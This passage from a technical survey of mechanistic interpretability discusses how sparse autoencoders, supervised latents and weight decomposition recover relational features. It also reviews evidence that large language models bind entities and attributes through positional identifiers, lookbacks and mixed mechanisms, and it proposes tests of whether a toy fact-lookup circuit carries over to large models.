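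An SAE sometimes needs several latents to represent one concept. Concepts such as colours, temperatures and days of the week form curves or surfaces in the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, a language model with MLPs. Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of SAE on one of its layers and found that each type covered these shapes with many overlapping latents. Among the latents for calendar years, some responded to the final digit, so they were active for every tenth year, while others carried information about the decade.

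They then looked for groups of latents that belong together, using a pairwise model of activity. Let $s_i$ be 1 if latent $i$ is active and −1 if it isn't:

$$p(s) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{i<j} J_{ij}s_is_j + \sum_i h_is_i\Big)$$

The $h_i$ account for how often each latent is active. After accounting for all the other latents, $J_{ij}$ is positive if two latents tend to be active together and negative if they tend not to be. On three known shapes, the pairwise model and a simpler measure of joint activity separated the groups most clearly, while comparing the latents' directions failed to separate them. The pairwise model also found a previously unlabelled group related to measurement error and imprecision in science.

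Given perfect latents for the lookup model, the method should recover the two parts of an address, the entity and the relation, without labels. A fact can contain only one entity, so the latents for Alice and Bob would have a strongly negative coupling, as would those for different relations. If the task draws entities and relations independently, the couplings between entity latents and relation latents would be close to zero. The SAEs that the write-up describes have fragmented latents, which would make this pattern less clear.

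The grouping method of Bhalla and colleagues couldn't recover a relative-magnitude code by itself, because its pairwise model uses only on/off states, which are the same for "a b" and "b a" if each latent stands for one token. Researchers would have to find the group first and then look at the values within it. Bhalla and colleagues describe the method as a workaround rather than a solution, because many latents respond to several things and obscure the pattern.

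*PolySAE* lets SAE latents interact in the decoder instead of only adding up. Its example is "Starbucks", whose meaning isn't "star" plus "coffee". Such interactions could help with codes that multiply vectors, but they would help little with the lookup model's address, which is already close to a sum.

### Giving each relation its own latent

Another response is to decide in advance what some latents should mean. *AlignSAE* (Yang, Guo et al., 2025) first trains an ordinary SAE on GPT-2's activations, then continues training with labelled relations. It reserves one latent for each relation and leaves thousands free. Extra loss terms reward the correct latent for activating, discourage the free latents from carrying the same information, and require the reserved latents to help predict the answer.

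One test used questions about 1,000 invented people and six relations, such as birth date and university. In the sixth layer, the latent reserved for the question's relation was the most active of the reserved latents for every test question, and for 91% of questions with unfamiliar wording. The ordinary SAE spread each relation across hundreds or thousands of latents.

Editing the reserved latents could also change answers. On a question about someone's birth date, adding the direction for "university" made the model name that person's university. The paper's main table gives a success rate of 84.7% for such swaps, although its abstract gives 94.8%. The rate fell to 23% when the added vector was five times larger. Most of the failures at that strength were still the right kind of answer, such as the wrong degree subject when the edit was meant to produce someone's degree.

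Without the loss term that keeps information out of the free latents, the correct reserved latent still ranked first about 70% of the time, but fewer than 5% of swaps succeeded. A latent can therefore identify a relation fairly well without giving much control over it.

On two-hop questions with 20 relations, the method's swaps also succeeded about four times as often as an ordinary SAE's. The method beat steering with a linear probe too, even though the probe identified relations almost perfectly.

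This is good evidence that labels can produce useful controls, but it is no evidence that the model itself has one feature per relation. Yang and colleagues point out that the supervised training created the one-to-one match. For the lookup model, reserving 110 latents might well produce perfect scores for entities and relations, but the experimenters would have supplied the structure they hoped to find.

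### Pairing echoes

Wattenberg and Viégas suggest a linear map for pairing up echo features. It suits additive matrix binding but is of little use for the pair-copying model, where a token has the same direction in both places.

The lookup model could contain echoes if some names serve as both entities and answers, since the address head would write one version of Alice and the payload head the other. But 100 such pairs are too few to test a fitted map in a 256-dimensional stream, because a matrix could fit them perfectly even with the answers shuffled. Holding out 20 pairs for testing wouldn't help much, because the other 80 don't necessarily determine what the map does to a new direction.

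In a small model, it is better to calculate the map from the weights. The two versions of Alice are her stream vector multiplied by each head's OV matrix. We can compute both directions for every name and check whether the SAE has a latent for each direction. Fitting a map to the latents alone makes more sense in large models, where the number of pairs can exceed the number of dimensions.

### Decomposing the weights

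One can also take apart the weights instead of the activations. Parameter decomposition writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^\top$$

Each piece reads one direction, $v_c$, and writes another, $u_c$. A second network learns to estimate how much the model needs each piece for every input. Training then shrinks or removes random combinations of the pieces that seem unnecessary and penalizes any change in the model's output. The aim is for every input to need only a few pieces.

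Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, applied this to a two-layer attention-only transformer with one head per layer. Each input contained a special token twice, the second time at the end, and the model had to predict the token that followed its first occurrence. The decomposition recovered the expected induction circuit. It needed only one piece for each query and key matrix and one for the first layer's value matrix. Each piece mattered mostly at the position where the circuit uses it.

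The task is easier than ordinary induction, though. Because the repeated token is always the same, the first layer only has to mark a position as "after the special token", which takes only one direction. The lookup model, by contrast, has to match 100 entities and ten relations. The reconstruction was also imperfect, because attention in the first layer differed noticeably from the original even though the outputs agreed.

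The method needed 11 pieces for the second layer's value matrix, which carries the token to copy, and about five were active at a time. There were 128 possible tokens, so the method didn't find one piece per token, but choosing five pieces out of 11 gives 462 combinations, more than enough to tell the tokens apart. The method therefore has much the same difficulty as the SAEs in giving each concept its own piece.

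Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, scaled the approach up to a four-layer language model with MLPs and 67 million parameters. To make the pieces more faithful, they also searched for which combinations of pieces did the most damage when removed. They found about 10,000 pieces in use, of which an average position needed 205. Some attention pieces spanned several heads, so the method can find a computation that no single head performs.

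With only the needed pieces switched on, the loss rose from 2.71 to 2.94, which the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. The decomposition held up fairly well against a 20-step search for damaging removals, but broke down completely against a 160-step search. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness isn't desirable, but the breakdown still leaves doubt about how faithfully the pieces represent the model.

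They also compared their method with transcoders, close relatives of SAEs that imitate an MLP layer using sparse latents. With the same number of active parts, the weight decomposition disturbed the model's predictions less than transcoders did. This advantage disappeared when they trained all the methods on the same objective, although the decomposition was less sensitive to differences between training and testing. It also split features into fragments less often.

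*Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) relates the components more closely to activations. In a head that detects repeated names, it found one component that responds to "John", another that writes "duplicate name", and a strong causal effect between them. Such a description covers both what a head reads and what it does with that input, whereas an SAE trained on one activation only lists the features present in it.

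Decomposing weights should help particularly with relational codes. Under additive matrix binding, the echoes of every concept come from the same pair of matrices, so the weights show why the echoes exist. Under a relative-magnitude code, the order comes from the attention scores, and the QK circuit should show why one token gets more attention than the other. The lookup model would be a demanding test, because its circuit is known and its task is harder than the one Christensen and Smith used. A successful decomposition would separate the address head from the payload head and show that the second layer matches entities with entities and relations with relations. If it instead returned hundreds of pieces for particular pairs, the method would have the same problem it was meant to solve.

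## Do large language models use the same mechanisms?

Large language models look up facts in their input in roughly the same way as the small fact-lookup model: they keep an address next to a payload and match a query against the address. But the address often contains something different. The small model builds it from the words of the fact, whereas language models often record whether the fact came first, second or third. (All the language models in this section have MLPs.)

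### Identifiers that link two words

Feng and Steinhardt, in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, tested how LLaMA models keep track of who lives where. In a typical prompt, Alice lives in the capital city of France and Bob lives in the capital city of Thailand, and the question is which city one of them lives in. They ran the model on two such prompts, copied the activations at one word from the second run into the first, and left the other stored activations unchanged.

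Copying one country's activations over another's, such as "Peru" over "France", made the model place Alice in Lima. Copying one person's activations over another's, such as "Carol" over "Alice", made it place Carol in Paris. The second result doesn't fit the small model's additive address. In that model, "Alice + lives-in" is stored next to the answer, so the address would still contain Alice after the swap, and a question about Carol would have no match.

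Feng and Steinhardt concluded that the model instead adds an identifier to each member of a pair:

$$\text{Alice's vector} = f_E(\text{Alice}) + b_E(1), \qquad \text{France's vector} = f_A(\text{France}) + b_A(1)$$

The vectors $b_E(1)$ and $b_A(1)$ mark the first pair, regardless of which person and country it contains. To answer a question about Alice, the model retrieves her identifier and then finds the country with the matching one. Like the additive address, this code is a sum, but the question and the answer share only an arbitrary identifier.

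To test the sum, they estimated the difference between the first and second identifiers from 500 samples and used it to exchange them. This table shows how often the model still agreed with the original prompt, after a correction for its bias towards later answers:

| Identifiers exchanged | Question about Alice | Question about Bob |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| The countries' | 0% | 3% |
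| The people's | 0% | 1% |
| Both | 97% | 99% |

Exchanging both sets restored the original pairs, as expected, while random vectors of the same length had almost no effect. Identifiers from one task also worked in another. With three pairs, where guessing gives 33% accuracy, the task's own identifiers gave 88% and those from a task about coloured shapes gave 71%. But the mechanism isn't universal. On multiple-choice questions, the fine-tuned model Tulu-13B stored each option together with its letter, without an identifier.

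Feng and Steinhardt also changed the positions that attention assigns to the two people's vectors, moving them past each other, and the answers barely changed. The identifiers could still contain information about order, because the model had already written them before the move, which would not have changed a vector meaning "second pair".

### A pointer to the right box

*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham et al., 2024) traces a mechanism that does use order. The prompts list the contents of seven boxes, as in "The apple is in Box F", and end with "Box F contains the". As in the fact-lookup task, the question reverses the order within the fact, here by putting the box before the object.

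Researchers found a circuit of 72 attention heads in Llama-7B that identifies which object is in a given box. The heads fall into four groups. The first group gathers information at the earlier mention of the box. The second brings that information to the box's label in the question, and the third moves it to the last token. These steps use V-composition. The fourth group uses the result in its queries (Q-composition) to attend to the correct object, then copies it.

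The middle two groups mainly pass on the object's position, which is a pointer in the sense used earlier. Copying their outputs from a question about the third box in one list into a question about the first box in another tends to make the model answer with the third object in the second list.

With all other heads fixed at their average outputs, the 72-head circuit matched the full model's accuracy of 66%. The same heads recovered 88–97% of the accuracy of three fine-tuned versions. But Prakash and colleagues left every MLP in place, so we don't know whether attention could do the task alone.

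### Matching on order twice

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, found a more elaborate version in Llama-3-70B. In one of their stories, Bob might fill a bottle with beer and Carla a cup with coffee, and the model has to say what Carla believes the cup contains. It numbers the characters, objects and drinks by order of appearance, then does two searches:

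| Search | Pointer at the last token | Address at the drink | Payload |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Second character, second object | Second character, second object | "Second drink" |
| Second | "Second drink" | "Second drink" | Coffee |

They tested the second search by copying the last token's activation from another story, where the answer was tea and tea was the first drink. Copying it at layers 34 to 52 changed the answer from coffee to beer, the first drink in the original story. Copying it after layer 56 changed the answer to tea. Beer wasn't the right answer to either question, so the earlier activation must have contained something like "first drink".

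Prakash and colleagues call this pattern a lookback and distinguish it from an induction head, which labels only the answer's location. The fact-lookup model is closer to a lookback, because its address head writes matching vectors at both the comma and the question mark. Its address also has two parts. The main difference is that the small model matches words, while Llama matches order numbers, at least in stories with only two characters.

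### Several mechanisms at once

Order numbers work less well in longer lists. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, studied nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, using pairs of prompts designed to make different mechanisms disagree. For example, the first prompt might pair Ann with ale, Joe with jam, Pete with pie and Tim with tea, and ask what Tim loves. The second pairs Joe with ale, Ann with pie, Pete with jam and Tim with tea, and asks about Ann. They copied the last token's activation from the second run into the first, just before the model fetched its answer:

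| Content of the copied activation | Answer on the first prompt |
|---|---|
| "Second clause" (positional) | Jam |
| "Ann" (lexical) | Ale |
| A pointer to "pie" (reflexive) | Pie |

When Gemma 2 2B was given 20 clauses, the positional mechanism determined nearly all the answers at the start and end of the list but only about 20% in the middle. Many of the remaining answers came from nearby clauses, so the order number seems to become less precise there.

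The lexical mechanism, the closest to the small model's address, helped most when the answer came last in its clause. It can't answer "Who loves pie?" directly, because "Ann" comes before "pie" and a language model can't copy "pie" backwards to Ann's position. In such cases the model used the reflexive pointer. To check that this was a pointer and not the answer itself, Gur-Arieh and colleagues copied the pointer for "cod" into a prompt that didn't mention cod. The model didn't answer "cod", but it did when they copied the activation one layer later, after the retrieval.

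They then fitted a reduced model, in which the score for the answer in clause $i$ is

$$Y_i = w_P\,\mathcal{N}(i \mid i_P, \sigma^2) + w_L\,[i = i_L] + w_R\,[i = i_R]$$

Here $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ are the clauses that the three mechanisms favour. The first term is a bell curve whose width depends on $i_P$, and each bracket equals 1 for the favoured clause and 0 for the others. The weights $w_L$ and $w_R$ also vary with the clause. After a softmax, the reduced model's predictions had an average similarity of 0.95 to those of Gemma 2 2B, on a scale from 0 to 1. With only the bell curve, it scored between 0.69 and 0.84, depending on where the answer came in its clause. A simpler model that always picked the clause favoured by the positional mechanism averaged 0.44, which is lower than the 0.5 scored by giving every clause the same probability.

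This is much the same arithmetic as in the invented colour–digit model, where a matching label and a matching position both add to a score. The addition is only approximate here, because the lexical signal had a larger effect when it pointed near the positional signal and a smaller effect when it pointed near the reflexive one.

Lee and colleagues also separated order and the entity's identity into two subspaces of the queries and keys. This supports the idea that one attention score can combine both.

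The mixture of mechanisms changes with the text. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues inserted filler sentences between the clauses, the lexical mechanism gradually weakened. With about 10,000 tokens of filler, the positional signal had almost disappeared from the first half of the list, except for the first clause.

### Entity and relation together

Most of these tasks can be solved by searching for one thing, while the fact-lookup model needs both the entity and the relation. Feng and Steinhardt tested facts with three parts (a name, a country and a hobby), but each test prompt kept one part the same in both facts, so the model could ignore it.

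Dai and colleagues required both parts. The grid they found in Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B has one axis for the entity's order number and another for the relation's, which looks like an additive address made of order numbers. But their questions had the form "given like Sean to Perm, Jose to?", which never names the relation. They avoided direct questions because the model could have answered those by matching words, so the experiment leaves out the case most like the small model's task. Relations with similar meanings also had similar codes, so the codes didn't depend only on order.

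For facts stored in the weights, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, edited the two parts separately. They found groups of SAE latents in Gemma 2 2B for concepts such as China and relations such as "capital of". Suppressing one group and strengthening another could change the question that the model answered:

| Task | Change the concept | Change the relation | Change both |
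|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about countries | 96% | 93% | 90% |
| Translating words | 75% | 98% | 64% |
| Transforming verbs | 48% | 23% | 19% |

The results for countries are what one would expect if the model combined two fairly independent parts. The results for verbs show that either this doesn't hold for every kind of relation or the method doesn't always find the right groups. Deng and colleagues chose some groups by how removing them changed the output, so the success rates are better evidence of control over the output than of how the model normally retrieves a fact.

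### Reasoning in two steps

Language models can use bindings in a second step. Feng and Steinhardt told LLaMA-65B that Elizabeth lives in the capital of France and that the person living in Paris likes tan, then asked which colour Elizabeth likes. Exchanging one set of identifiers reduced accuracy from 73–79% to 24–28%, and exchanging both sets restored it to 71–77%. The second step therefore uses the binding, but the experiment doesn't show how the model finds the colour.

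Ni, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking and Understanding Compositional Relational Reasoning of LLMs*, looked for attention heads that different two-step tasks share. One task gives facts such as "John has an apple" and "Mary has a dog", and the model has to complete "Mary has a kind of" with "animal". The model has to find "dog" in the prompt and then use its stored knowledge that a dog is an animal, whereas Guo and colleagues' small model is given both facts in its input. GPT-4 averaged 71.5% on the 384 tasks.

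Ni and colleagues traced eight tasks that Vicuna-33B could solve. Several heads appeared in more than one task, including induction heads and heads that carry information from a worked example to the new question. Four heads responded to whether a statement was true or false. A small classifier given only the activity of these four was 87% accurate on a different dataset of sentence pairs, compared with 91% for the whole Vicuna-7B model.

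Forcing some of the shared heads to attend to the right words also raised Vicuna-33B's accuracy to near or above that of Llama-3-70B, depending on the kind of task. This shows that the heads matter, but the gain is less impressive than it looks because the experimenters had to know where the right words were. A milder version used attention weights from other heads in the model, but it selected the weights that best matched the desired pattern, so it also relied on information that the model lacked.

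### How much carries over?

The main reason to expect the same mechanisms in large models is that they use the same attention equations as small ones. In both, a softmax can combine several partial matches into a clear winner, and a head can read an address and copy a separate payload. The circuits for entity tracking and lookbacks show that trained language models do this. Guo and colleagues' successful prediction about fine-tuning Llama 2 7B is also evidence, but less specific.

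Models with the same equations can learn different circuits. GPT-2 small and Adhikari's one-layer model both suppress a repeated name, but at different stages. Language models' results on transitive inference are mixed.

*What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (Li and Webb, 2026) tested transfer more directly. Earlier work had found three kinds of heads that language models use to continue abstract patterns such as ABA and ABB. Li and Webb trained a model the size of GPT-2 small from scratch on a similar task. The model learned the heads that infer the pattern, but not the two kinds that apply it. Instead, it applied the pattern by gradually rotating the vectors at the last position. Li and Webb suggest that training on more varied rules might produce the missing heads.

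They also trained models to bind entities to attributes. Swapping the average vectors for the two identifiers reversed the answers every time in a transformer, and also in a network made only of MLP layers. Finding identifiers in a language model therefore doesn't show that attention created them. With a vocabulary of five tokens, however, the swap worked only 23% of the time, compared with nearly every time for larger vocabularies. This is a reason for caution about toy models with very few symbols, such as Adhikari's, which uses six names.

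MLPs could also change the address by turning the sum of an entity and a relation into a vector specific to that pair. Normalization makes the effect of any one part depend on the size of everything else in the residual stream, which in a language model includes information for many other tasks. Heads that several tasks share may not be ideal for any one of them. Ni and colleagues warn that conclusions from models trained from scratch on one task may not apply to existing language models, and this warning seems right for the details of a circuit.

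None of these experiments tests for a relative-magnitude code in a language model. The nearest result comes from Feng and Steinhardt, who moved identifiers by different amounts within the same subspace and found that the model could tell them apart if they were far enough from each other. The amount therefore matters, but it distinguishes one pair from another rather than the order of two items in a single sum. One could test for a relative-magnitude code by finding a head that copies two names to the same place, exchanging their amounts and checking whether their roles reverse.

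### What would be a fair test?

A fair test needs a prediction that follows from the small model's mechanism but not from rival mechanisms. Guo and colleagues' prediction about distracting chains in Llama 2 7B was too general to meet this standard. Experimenters should also make the prediction before examining the large model and test it on varied text.

The additive address makes a suitable prediction. Take one attention head and the question "Where does Alice work?", and let $s$ be the head's score for each fact before the softmax. If the address is a sum, the scores should obey the same rule as in the small model:

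$$s(\text{Alice works}) + s(\text{Bob lives}) = s(\text{Alice lives}) + s(\text{Bob works})$$

This should hold on average after controlling for where the facts appear. A model with MLPs could easily break the rule, so passing the test would be informative.

The model's mistakes would also help show which mechanism it uses. If it searches by words, wrong answers should come mostly from facts that share the person or the relation, wherever they are in the text. If it searches by order, they should come from neighbouring facts, whoever those are about.

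Passing both tests would not show whether the relation part means "works in" or "second relation". To find out, researchers could estimate the difference vector between "works in" and "lives in" from texts that mention work second, then add it to an address in a text that mentions work first. The model should then use the edited fact to answer questions about work if the vector represents meaning, or about whichever relation came second if it represents order.
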